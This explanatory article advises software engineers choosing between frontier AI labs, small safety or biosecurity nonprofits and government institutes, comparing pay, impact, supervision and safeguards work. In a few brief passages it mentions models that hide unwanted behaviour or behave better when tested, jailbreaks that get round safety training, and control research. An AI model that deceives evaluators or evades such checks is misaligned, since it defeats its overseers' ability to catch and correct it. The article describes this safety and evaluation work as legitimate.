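# Software engineers who want to reduce AI and biological catastrophic risk: frontier AI labs or small mission-driven organisations

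## The employers, the jobs and the choice between them

Software engineers who want their work to lower the chance of a global catastrophe can choose between two main kinds of employer. They can join a large company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or a small organisation, often a nonprofit, founded to make advanced AI or biotechnology less dangerous. Government institutes are a third, smaller group. Pay differs between these employers. An engineer at a large AI company may also help build the technology that worries them.

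### The two risks and where they meet

The worry about AI is that a model can develop tendencies its makers did not intend, because engineers train it on data and reward some of its outputs rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Such tendencies matter more as models run code and work for long stretches without supervision. Anthropic put this hazard first among the 88 risk factors in its 2026 share prospectus, warning investors that its models may act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", as Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports. The biological worry is that a state, a group or one person could build or alter a pathogen so that it spreads easily and kills many people, and then release it. Most people who might try lack the skill to pick a workable design, obtain the DNA, turn it into live virus and work out why the experiment keeps failing.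 AI could increase this risk, because a model that advised on those steps as well as an experienced virologist would put the attempt within reach of more people. An engineer can help reduce it by working on the model, so that it refuses to help and someone notices the people who get round the refusal, or on the software that checks DNA orders before a supplier ships them.

### Frontier AI labs

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The word "lab" dates from when these companies were research groups, and it understates their size. Anthropic had a team of around 40 in April 2022, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. It had roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which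 draws on the company's registration filing. Over those twenty-one months, it grew by an average of almost 50 people a week, net of departures. Many of the small organisations described below employ fewer than 50 people in total.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $107 billion, including private sales of stock to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and calls the offering the biggest in history.

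OpenAI's size is less certain. In March 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 staff to 8,000 by the end of the year, with most of the new jobs in product development, engineering, research and sales. The Indian Express carried the story in *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, which noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which is a far larger company.

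The labs and the small organisations differ more clearly in size than in purpose. According to WGCU, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it was on a path to develop AI safely. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It also sets out a trust of financially disinterested members with the power to elect a majority of the board.

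How much this binds the company is open to dispute. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and he described the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is one close reader's judgement, and documents written for investors tend to read this way. Anthropic's commercial position is clearer. It took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, mostly from selling access to its models, and it has to keep training better ones to keep its customers.

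### Small organisations and government institutes

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, asked hiring managers at more than ten AI safety organisations what they needed. BlueDot describes these employers as mission-driven groups of fewer than 50 people whose salaries cannot compete with those of big technology companies. The managers came from technical research, policy and communications, so the description fits AI groups better than it fits biosecurity ones. For an engineer, the useful way to sort small organisations is by what they do:

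- Independent evaluation. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can or will do, including dangerous things. METR and Apollo Research run such tests from outside the labs, and their engineers build the simulated computers in which a model attempts a task and the software that scores the attempt.

- Safety research. Redwood Research, for example, works on methods that would keep a model from doing serious harm even if the model were trying to.

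- AI security. Part of this work is protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model. Another part is finding out how well models can break into other people's systems. Irregular, a venture-backed company, does this kind of testing, which is a reminder that "small and mission-driven" does not always mean a charity.

- Biosecurity. SecureDNA provides software that screens orders for made-to-order DNA, and SecureBio looks for new pathogens in wastewater, among other projects.

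The limit of 50 people is a rule of thumb, and organisations outgrow it. In April 2022, Anthropic would have met both criteria for a small mission-driven organisation. Someone who joined then for that reason and stayed was working at one of the world's largest AI companies four years later.

Government bodies are a third kind of employer. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and employs engineers to build the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is its smaller US counterpart. The UK institute neither sells models nor depends on donations, and it reports its findings directly to officials who can act on them. However, its engineers are subject to civil service rules on pay and security vetting, and ministers can change its priorities. In February 2025, the British government renamed it from the AI Safety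 Institute and narrowed its focus towards criminal misuse and national security.

### Four kinds of engineering job at a lab

An engineer at an AI lab may work on safety full-time or not at all. Applicants can seldom tell which from the job title, since Anthropic and OpenAI both give many engineers the title "member of technical staff". They learn more by asking what the team produces.

Engineers in safety research roles test new ideas for making AI systems safe. An engineer might deliberately train a copy of a model to hide an unwanted behaviour, then check whether a proposed detection method finds it. The work produces research findings, and they often show that the method failed.

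Once a method works, engineers in safety implementation roles make it run for millions of users. They might build a filter that checks each request to a deployed model and flags those that look like attempts to grow a dangerous virus. The filter has to work in a fraction of a second and without blocking a microbiology student's homework questions. Engineers who have worked on payment fraud or spam will find the problem familiar.

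Security engineers protect the company's systems, especially the model weights. For example, they can limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights, so that copying them would take an intruder long enough that someone would notice.

The remaining jobs are in general product and model-training work. An engineer working on model training might write the software that keeps thousands of chips busy through a run that lasts for weeks. Posts from autumn 2026 on OpenAI's *Engineering* page are a fair sample of the product work. They cover storage for more than a billion ChatGPT users, the company's use of the version-control system Git, and its advertising software. Some of these engineers, called "forward deployed engineers", build AI systems inside client companies. Barron's estimated, in an analysis that Mint republished, that Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 800 of them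 in mid-November 2026, and that most had joined within the past year. That is between 6 and 8 percent of the two companies' combined staff. The estimate is rough because neither company discloses the number, and Barron's worked from LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions.

The objection that lab work speeds up AI is most relevant to this last kind of job, and an engineer who applies to a lab "to work on safety" can easily end up in one.

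In all four, engineers now spend less of the day writing code. According to the prospectus figure cited by Mint, Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, so an engineer there presumably spends much of the day deciding what to build and checking the models' code.

### What "no prior experience" can mean

Applicants often say that they have no relevant experience, and the phrase runs together three gaps that have little to do with one another.

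Some software engineers have never done machine learning. A back-end engineer at a payments company, for example, may have read about AI risk for years without ever training a model. This inexperience matters a good deal for a job running experiments on models, but much less for one securing the servers that store them.

Others have never studied AI risk. An engineer at an advertising firm may train models every day without having asked how a model could pass a safety test but behave badly outside it. The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot accept a strong record from elsewhere, because few people have five years of direct work in AI safety. They still want candidates who have thought about the problem and can explain in their own terms why it matters, ideally ones whose past career choices reflect that concern.

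The remaining gap is knowledge of biology. An engineer who can easily move terabytes of data may not know what a sequencing machine produces or why two harmless-looking stretches of DNA could be dangerous together. Engineers rarely need this knowledge outside biosecurity organisations and the lab teams that deal with biological misuse.

None of the three is a lack of engineering experience, although people hear "no safety experience" that way. BlueDot's composite sketch of the engineer several organisations want describes someone who has already shipped high-quality code somewhere demanding and can turn a vague request into a working system. A new graduate and a ten-year veteran may both have "no safety experience", but the same advice will rarely suit both.

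### Comparing one job with another

People who choose jobs for their effect on the world lean on three ideas, and each can point to a different employer.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a lab offers an engineer a job in misuse detection, and the runner-up would do the work 90% as well. By accepting, the engineer adds only 10% of the job's value, plus any effect of the runner-up working elsewhere. Now suppose a biosecurity group has searched for a year and will leave its post empty if the same engineer declines. Taking that job adds its whole value. Leaving aside what the runner-up does next, the lab job would need to be ten times as valuable for the engineer to have the same impact in either role.

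The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. A company that grows by almost 50 people a week may hire both finalists, in which case the engineer displaces nobody and all of their work is additional. If the team's work increases risk, the engineer's effect is negative, and being hard to replace is a reason not to join. A full comparison also subtracts what the engineer would have achieved in the next-best job.

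Career capital means the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that make later work more effective. An engineer who spends three years protecting model weights at a lab could then run security for a nonprofit that could not have trained her, and her savings would let her accept its lower salary.

Savings are the part of career capital that the press has covered. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined holdings of Anthropic's employees at $232 billion after the listing, and Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites an estimate that 96 percent of them held shares worth more than $1 million. Those are paper values, and they belong to people who joined before the listing. A new recruit would normally receive stock at about the market price, without that earlier gain. The price can also fall. The shares closed at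 $97.17 on their first day, and Mint reports that within a week they had closed at $83.37, roughly the offering price.

Personal fit is how well a particular person would do in a job, compared with the others who could do it and with that person's own alternatives. Suppose an engineer who has spent eight years keeping large databases running has offers from a safety research team and a security team at the same lab. The security job may be the better choice if she would be an average research engineer but one of the best infrastructure specialists the security team could hire, even if she believes research matters more in general. She might do badly at a nonprofit with two programmers, where she would soon have to do work outside her specialty, such as fixing the website.

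## The case for going straight to a frontier lab

People who advise engineers to apply first to a frontier lab argue that making the most capable models safe requires experimenting on them, and that only the labs' own staff have access to all the models, chips and code this takes. Most of the work in these experiments is software engineering. Some safety work, such as running the safeguards on a product with a billion users, exists only at the labs. Engineers there also learn quickly, which is useful if they later leave, and they can donate some of their shares while they work there.

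These claims support different jobs. The argument about access to the models supports taking a safety research role, but not working on the company's advertising software. The donation argument applies equally to both.

### Access to models, chips and code

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in August 2024), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes the access argument most fully. It argues that a safety researcher inside a company might have stronger models, more computing power, better experimental infrastructure, more information and stronger collaborators. Someone drafting the rules for a safe release would work alongside the people who have to follow them. The nonprofit discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, but the article's overall verdict on lab jobs is only that "it's complicated".

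Suppose an engineer suspects that a frontier lab's model behaves better when it recognises a test. She can send it prompts and read the replies from outside the lab, but if she works there she can also examine the model's internal activity, retrain a copy with one thing changed, and compare it with versions saved earlier in training. These experiments require the model's weights, and the comparison also requires the earlier versions, which companies rarely release. An outsider can run similar experiments on open-weight models, but then has to argue that the results carry over to the most capable closed models.

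Outsiders may soon get more access to frontier labs. According to Zvi, Anthropic has committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company, whether or not its rivals do the same. How much this weakens the case for joining a lab depends on what the evaluators are allowed to do. They would have most of what an employee has if they could run their own experiments on the weights and publish without permission, but not if they could only read internal reports.

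A job at a lab doesn't guarantee access to its resources, either. OpenAI publicly promised 20 percent of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than today's. Several senior staff in safety roles left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and 80,000 Hours notes that the team had reportedly not received the promised share. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Access is still a strong reason to join a lab for research on the newest models, but applicants should ask how much computing power their team would get and who could take it away.

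### Experiments as engineering

The claim that safety research is short of engineers goes back to Andy Jones's *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021). Jones worked at Anthropic, which he described as "bottlenecked on aligned engineering talent". In his account, before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, people could mostly only predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. GPT-3 was weak, but it plausibly had early versions of the same faults, so researchers could look for them and try out fixes. That work took hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom software, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage projects of that size.

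Jones had only two hard requirements: a candidate must be a great software engineer and easy to get on with. He also listed traits that were common among Anthropic's engineers, although several of them had just one or none:

- experience with distributed systems, meaning software that runs across many machines

- experience with numerical systems

- caring about AI safety and thinking about it a lot

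- comfort reading current machine-learning papers

- expertise in something hard to find, such as security, infrastructure, data or social science

Jones's test for engineers was whether, with a few weeks' work, they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch or fix a serious bug in it. When he met people, he also asked for their thoughts on AI and the future, and hoped for a considered answer. One reader replied that he was a good developer who knew almost no machine learning. Jones estimated that someone who already knew the mathematics (multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability) would need the equivalent of a few months' full-time study before a lack of machine-learning knowledge stopped being the main obstacle to getting hired.

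Jones's evidence was a few anecdotes from a company that wanted applicants, though they were specific. The GPT-3 paper listed two engineers first, and one of Anthropic's most purely research-focused staff had just spent a week rewriting the protocol its programs use to call one another. When another reader complained that "great" was vague, Jones answered that he and others had tried to define it and had lost track of what they were looking for.

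The main claim is less dated than the test. Anthropic's careers page in November 2026, *Shape how AI meets the world*, still says that the company's engineers do a lot of research, that all its papers have engineers as authors, and that about half its technical staff joined without machine-learning experience. But a coding model can now draft a change to PyTorch, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. The test therefore shows less about a person than it did in 2021, unless they can also tell whether the draft is good.

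In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs fellowships for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Its write-up, *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, suggests that experienced engineers get far more out of AI tools than junior ones do. They recognise badly designed code and correct it, whereas juniors often accept it and build on it until somebody has to rewrite it all. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. MATS Research presents this as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Still, it fits what the tools do, and it means that Jones's argument now applies most strongly to engineers with several years of experience.

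### Safeguards on a deployed model

MATS Research also found that nobody outside the frontier labs can study how to turn safety ideas into production systems, because a safeguard has to cut harmful output without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

One way to build a safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This training changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else, so training it to refuse questions about viruses can also make it refuse a vaccine researcher's questions or ignore part of an unrelated instruction. Engineers have to test the model on many kinds of task before and after the change, and they may reject a version that refuses every dangerous request if it has become worse at programming.

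The alternative is to leave the weights alone and filter the requests, which is hard because nearly all of them are harmless. In an invented example, a lab receives 100 million requests a day, of which 100 are real attempts to build a weapon. A filter that catches 95 percent of the attempts and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everything else will find 95 attempts and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Blocking every flagged request would infuriate customers, and no team of analysts could read them all. So engineers add a slower, more careful check that looks only at the flagged requests. If it keeps 95 percent of the real attempts and discards 99 percent of the false alarms, analysts receive about 1,090 cases a day, of which 90 are real, while the other ten real attempts get through. A large team could handle that caseload.

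Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards*, a job advertisement online in January 2026, describes work of this kind. For example, a company might build a biology tutor on Claude through the API, which lets other firms' software use the model, and a student might start asking the tutor how to grow a dangerous virus. The engineer builds the system that detects this, which can act against the account automatically or send the case to an internal dashboard for an analyst to review. She also builds the dashboard, which is presumably why Anthropic wants both Python and TypeScript. If several accounts misuse the model in the same way, she reports the pattern to the research teams, who train the model to resist it. She also analyses users' reports of inappropriate content or accounts.

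Anthropic wanted five to ten or more years of software engineering experience for this job, preferably in combating spam, fraud or other abuse. Experience with "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety training, was a bonus. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) appears to be the same advertisement six months later with a more senior title, which is a small sign that the requirements have risen.

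Somebody also has to check that the detection works. Anthropic now uses an AI agent to look for misuse in real traffic, and its job advert *Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals* sought people to test that agent. They assemble examples of abuse, including attempts at cyberattacks and biological weapons, then measure how many of the agent's flags are correct and how many of the real cases it finds. The tests run again whenever anyone changes the agent, its instructions or the underlying model, and a change has to pass before it goes live.

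The commercial side of the job is more visible at OpenAI. Its November 2026 job listing, *Software Engineer, API Safety*, calls for someone comfortable trading off risk against speed, reliability and convenience for developers, and describes the team's work as critical to launching new models. A good safeguard may therefore also bring a release forward, which matters to anyone worried about accelerating AI development.

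Much of the safety work at these companies has little to do with catastrophe. The role in OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* listing involves building internal tools, with a focus on mental health and vulnerable users. That work is worthwhile, but it does not address pandemic risk. *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), by a product engineer who joined in May 2024 and left about a year later, gives a similar picture. He saw many people building safety systems, more than he thought outsiders would guess, but they focused more on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons than on AI systems that seek power. He did not work on safety himself. An applicant should ask which harms the team covers.

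MATS Research is probably right that outsiders cannot do this work, because it depends on user traffic and code that labs keep private. But that doesn't make any one engineer hard to replace, since a lab that cannot launch a model without its safeguards has a strong reason to fill the job.

### Moving from a product team to a safety team

An engineer who cannot get a safety job at a lab might take a product job there and transfer later. This plan has some support from MATS Research, which found that labs fill implementation roles largely from their existing engineers, who already know the company's systems and standards. The advertisements above show that labs also recruit from outside.

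However, MATS Research gives no figure for how many product engineers make the move, or how long they wait. *Reflections on OpenAI*, by an engineer who worked on the company's coding agent, Codex, gives one encouraging example. When his team needed help to launch Codex, it asked the managers of ChatGPT for experienced engineers, and two arrived the next day. But those engineers moved from one product to another, for a launch the company badly wanted. A request to leave a busy product for a safety team might take longer.

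80,000 Hours has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing roles to try for different ones. Anyone relying on a transfer should ask a manager on the safety team, before accepting the product job, how many people that team took from elsewhere in the company last year. If the answer is vague, it would be safer to judge the product job as if the transfer will never happen.

Some jobs fall in between. Anthropic's *Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools* role involved building software for its researchers, such as interfaces for collecting human feedback and tools for launching complex experiments, and required no background in machine learning or research. An engineer in that job would get to know safety researchers and their problems. But the same tools serve the researchers who make the models more capable, so not all of her work would count as safety work.

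### One engineer among thousands

Some people hope to make a lab more careful from within. On its careers page, Anthropic promises engineers "as much input into Anthropic's direction as anyone else", but formal voting power is less equal. Anthropic told investors that a special share would give its seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Other employees receive stock that carries votes only on certain limited questions. Zvi points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the company's trust, so the staff have some power as a group, though one person among 5,300 has very little.

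Engineers have more informal influence, but it is mostly over what to build. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, the former engineer described a company where small groups started projects without asking permission and the team doing the work usually made the technical decisions. Three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating before OpenAI chose to launch one. A safeguards engineer at such a company could probably get a better filter into production on her own initiative, but she would be much less likely to be able to delay a model's release. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees when he left and has grown a good deal since.

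Staff have changed a lab's course when many of them acted together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he regained control after employees threatened to leave. The employees thereby defeated the body that was meant to supervise the company. 80,000 Hours seems right to advise against taking a lab job mainly to influence the lab's culture or decisions, and to treat any such influence as a bonus.

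### What an engineer learns, and what it costs

The case for labs as a place to learn is easier to make. 80,000 Hours ranks them among the best sources of career capital for AI safety, because their staff see new models early, work with people who will shape the technology, and gain a credential that other employers recognise. Career capital matters most to people who are early in their careers or changing direction, since their first job in the field is likely to have little direct impact.

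*Reflections on OpenAI*, an engineer's account of his year there, supports this. He had already founded a company, and he still found it "hard to imagine learning more anywhere else". He learned how a small experiment grows into a full training run, and that the largest runs resemble the engineering of any giant distributed system, with strange failures that somebody has to track down. He also learned to estimate how many chips a product needs from how quickly users expect an answer. About 17 people, eight of them engineers, built Codex in seven weeks. He returned early from paternity leave to take part, then worked until 11 or midnight most nights and through most weekends.

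Little of that was about safety, and not all of it would be useful at a nonprofit. He mentions one niche Codex feature whose chips cost as much as the entire infrastructure of his previous company. An engineer who has only worked with such budgets may have to learn to manage without them. Safety skills do at least transfer between labs. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* (2025), the new head of Anthropic's Safeguards team said he had left similar work at Google DeepMind because he "couldn't pass up the chance to help". He wrote that in a recruitment thread a few weeks after starting, so it is better evidence of why specialists move than of what the job is like.

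Working at a frontier lab can also damage an engineer's career capital, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. People's views drift towards those of their colleagues, so someone who joins believing the company takes too many risks may stop believing it for purely social reasons. Governments and independent evaluators may be wary of a former lab employee, particularly one who still owns shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. It has stopped, but another company could try something similar. High pay that rewards staying keeps some people in jobs after they have concluded they should leave. An engineer who plans to move to an evaluation group later can reduce these problems by keeping friends outside the company and spending much less than she earns.

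### Giving shares away

Anthropic offers to match employees' donations of equity one for one, up to 25 percent of their grant. If a recruit receives shares worth $400,000 (an invented figure) and donates a quarter, the company adds $100,000, and charities receive $200,000 of stock. Longer-serving staff have better terms. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company gives three shares for each one they pledge, and that about half the workforce takes part.

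The listing in November 2026 gave these gifts a public price. Before then, employees depended on occasional sales that the company arranged. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* describes one in April 2026 at about $26 a share. The match now rises and falls with the share price. At the prices Canelakes gives, a gift and match worth $200,000 when trading opened would have been worth about $157,000 at the close of the third day.

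Turning the stock into money for charities also takes time. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after two early opportunities to sell, most will have to set the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many will wait 60 days before it goes through. Some will give their shares to donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors later recommend grants. Canelakes notes that these funds need not pay anything out in a given year. A new recruit would also normally have to wait for her shares to vest.

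The windfall may weaken the case for joining a lab in order to donate. TechCrunch, cited by Canelakes, estimates that employees have already pledged about $23 billion, with roughly $53 billion in matches at $95 a share. If only 1 percent of that total went to reducing catastrophic risks, it would be $760 million, and the recruit's $200,000 would add little. This is far from certain, since staff may favour global health or animal welfare and the shares may fall. But if much of the money reaches AI safety and biosecurity groups, they will be looking for engineers more than for donors.

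## The case for a small organisation, and how its teams differ

Most small organisations cannot pay what a frontier lab pays, so they compete for engineers mainly by offering responsibility. FAR.AI is a nonprofit that researches AI safety and looks for weaknesses in frontier models. It had 15 technical staff in spring 2026, according to its advertisement for a *Head of Engineering (Research)*. One more engineer would have increased that number by about 7 percent, whereas one more recruit at Anthropic adds about 0.02 percent to the headcount. Redwood Research is smaller than FAR.AI, with one to ten people according to its entry in 80,000 Hours' directory of employers.

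These percentages overstate the advantage of small organisations, because an engineer at a lab also works in a team. If 15 people build a lab's misuse filter, a new member adds the same 7 percent, and the filter covers far more users than anything FAR.AI runs. A better argument for small organisations is that an engineer may be harder to replace there, since a small group that needs one unusual person may not find one. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, routinely hires fewer people than it planned to. Those jobs are in grantmaking, however, and one commenter complained that organisations in the field plead for applicants and then reject them because too many apply. An engineer can get some idea of how replaceable she would be by asking how long the job has been open.

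### Work that labs cannot or will not do

When a lab tests its own model and declares it safe to release, outsiders have to trust a company that loses money if the release is late. METR has no model to sell. In its August 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR says it ran the first independent safety evaluations, informally with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2022, and the first evaluations of models that a company was using internally. METR wrote the advertisement to attract applicants, but its published results are also reassuring because they point in different directions. One series of measurements, showing that models can complete longer and longer tasks, is among the best-known evidence of rapid progress in AI. Another METR study, which a company that sells coding tools would have had little reason to run, found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers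 down.

Some other work, such as SecureBio's monitoring of wastewater and nasal swabs, is neglected because nobody can sell the result. In *SecureBio Detection is Hiring Software Engineers* (2026), Kaufman, who leads the team, describes its network as the largest of its kind in the world. If donors stopped paying for it, no AI company would have a commercial reason to take it over.

Outside evaluators are only partly independent. METR needs the labs to give it access, and tells applicants in *Platform Engineer, Application Security* that its mission requires "a high degree of trust from frontier AI labs", as well as from governments and the public. A lab might be slower to invite back an evaluator that embarrassed it. FAR.AI tests models before release for companies such as OpenAI, so it has an incentive to keep those customers happy. Both are still more credible than a lab's own team, but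 they can't demand access as a regulator could.

An engineer at a small organisation also does little to speed up AI. In Zvi's reading of Anthropic's share filing, the core of the company's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company will lose to its rivals if that fails. A safeguards engineer at Anthropic doesn't work on that directly, but she helps sell the products that pay for it. An engineer at METR doesn't contribute to training runs or sales. She may still speed up progress somewhat, since labs can use METR's open-source tools and treat its measurements as targets, but her effect seems likely to be much smaller than that of someone who trains models.

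### Breadth and ownership

Engineers at small AI safety organisations have published few accounts of their working lives, so applicants have to rely mostly on job advertisements. These are fairly good evidence about duties and pay, but weaker evidence about what working at these organisations is like.

Engineers at small organisations have broad duties. METR (2026) advertised in June for someone to run the cloud systems behind its evaluations. Much of the work is specialised, such as keeping many thousands of containers (small isolated computing environments) running at once. But the same engineer also sets up accounts for new colleagues, helps with office IT, and is the first person colleagues ask when something breaks. METR's evaluation engineers have even broader duties. They run a model on a set of tasks, read the transcripts for bugs, design the graphs, and write up the results for regulators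 and the public. They also keep several evaluations on schedule while dealing with contacts at the labs.

Anthropic's safeguards engineers, by comparison, build detection systems and their dashboards. That is a broad role for a lab, but someone else can manage the laptops. An engineer who hopes to become one of the best in the world at a narrow speciality would probably get more practice at a lab.

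At a small organisation, an engineer who owns decisions often also covers a wide range of work. Kaufman wanted one senior engineer to own all the cloud infrastructure that his team's detection work runs on. In its advertisement for a *Research Engineer*, FAR.AI encourages engineers to propose new research directions and credits them as authors on papers. Anthropic tells applicants that it works "as a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts", so a recruit has less say over the direction but many more colleagues working on it.

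Labs differ in how much autonomy they give engineers. The former Codex engineer who described small groups at OpenAI starting projects without permission had a good deal of it. Meta, which also trains large models, seems more hierarchical in Saxe's insider account, *What it was like working on LLMs and security at Meta (2022-2026)*. When a team finished a piece of work, its technical lead would typically draft a post about it for the company's internal social network. The team would edit the post together, publish it the next morning, when most people would see it, then count the likes and think about their performance ratings. Saxe also enjoyed the network, which was full of good technical argument. A team of 15 doesn't need such a network to find out what its members have been doing, though the director's opinion may matter even more when there is only one director.

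### Supervision

Small organisations often have too few people who can manage and teach, which fits MATS Research's finding that supervisors are scarce across the field. For example, when FAR.AI had 12 full-time staff, it said in its *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)* notice that it would interview only exceptional candidates until it had added management capacity.

FAR.AI has since tried to fix the problem. It now promises research engineers code review, pair programming and regular one-to-one meetings, and it expected its head of engineering to spend 90 percent of the job building and managing the team. METR offers a budget for management coaching, according to METR's *Careers*, and has advertised for a *Platform Engineer Intern*, which suggests that someone there has time to teach. So it is too sweeping to say that small organisations in general offer "little mentoring".

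However, a growing organisation hires people who need managing as well as managers. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 technical staff to 30 within 18 months, which would make half the team new. It requires candidates for *Senior Research Engineer* to have mentored other engineers, and an experienced recruit may well give more supervision than she gets. That would suit someone with ten years in the industry, but a person in her first or second job should find out who would review her code, whether at a lab or a nonprofit.

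### Codebases, offices and publishing

Small organisations have less code, which makes some tasks faster. In *Observations from Outside Meta*, an engineer who spent 14 years at the company recalls that building a program from scratch often took 20 to 30 minutes there, compared with one or two at a later employer. That employer was not an AI safety group, but the engineer attributed the slow builds to Meta's enormous shared codebase, which a nonprofit of 30 people does not have. Mint reports that Anthropic's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so its codebase must be growing fast. New engineers there have to learn their way around a lot of code that no colleague wrote by hand.

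The smaller systems can still be difficult. METR's security engineers build the barriers around unreleased models that write and run their own code for days at a time, and SecureBio processes more than 50 billion pairs of DNA readings a week. METR also publishes some of its software, while few labs let outsiders see much of theirs. Its 2025 *Senior Software Engineer* advertisement pointed applicants to its open-source work so they could judge the quality of the code before applying.

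A small employer does not necessarily offer flexible location either. METR wants technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week. Kaufman's two openings were in person in Cambridge, Massachusetts, although Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* later listed a remote engineering job elsewhere in SecureBio. Anthropic asks most staff to be in an office for only a quarter of their time. FAR.AI is the most flexible of the four. It hires in most countries and asks its senior engineers for two hours' overlap with the Berkeley working day. Foreign engineers who want to move to the United States may find it easier to do so through a nonprofit. METR, for example, can sponsor an H-1B work visa without going through the annual lottery.

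FAR.AI gives its researchers more freedom to publish than most employers do. "We don't censor our researchers," it tells candidates for its *Research Lead* role, asking only that they protect confidential information and make clear when they are speaking for the organisation. This freedom matters most when a result would embarrass a lab. FAR.AI reports that it found major problems with an Anthropic model on the day of the model's release. An Anthropic employee who found the same problems would have needed the company's agreement to publish them. METR's staff are probably less free to publish than FAR.AI's, because they hold confidential information from several labs and could lose access if they revealed it.

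### Pay

SecureBio and FAR.AI pay less than big technology companies, as an applicant would expect after reading BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. But METR now advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

The table compares jobs that an experienced software engineer might apply for. The ranges exclude equity, meaning shares or options in the employer. FAR.AI, SecureBio and METR can't offer equity because they are nonprofits.

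| Job | Advertised in 2026 | Annual salary (US dollars) | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, software engineer for data pipelines (Kaufman) | June | 165,000–190,000 | No |
| SecureBio, senior cloud infrastructure engineer (Kaufman) | June | 195,000–220,000 | No |
| FAR.AI, *Senior Research Engineer* | June | 150,000–250,000 | No |
| METR, cloud infrastructure engineer | June | 285,548–428,581 | No |
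| METR, member of technical staff | June | 285,548–503,116 | No |
| METR, application security engineer | October | 328,000–579,000 | No |
| Anthropic, software engineer, safeguards | January | 320,000–425,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, staff software engineer, safeguards | July | 320,000–485,000 | Yes |

SecureBio's highest figure is $100,000 below Anthropic's lowest, but METR's range for a security engineer starts and ends higher than Anthropic's range for a staff safeguards engineer. The jobs differ, so METR might not pay a given person more, but the ranges show that working at a nonprofit does not always mean accepting lower pay. METR's pay has also risen quickly. In April 2025 it had about 30 people and offered a senior platform engineer $240,558 to $318,138, according to a repost of its *Senior Software Engineer* advertisement. Advice about METR that is more than a year old may therefore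 be wrong.

Kaufman says the pipelines job is roughly equivalent to L4 to L5 at Google and the senior one to L5 to L6, so a Google engineer can see what she would give up by moving.

The labs offer more than every nonprofit through equity, but the amount is hard to determine because the job advertisements don't state it. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the company's cost at more than $100,000 per employee per month. Most of that is equity rather than wages. *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, from NDTV Profit, reports that Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay in the first half of 2026. Divided among all 5,300 people it employed in September, that is more than $400,000 each for six months. This figure excludes the company's restricted stock, which it did not have to count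 as a cost before the listing.

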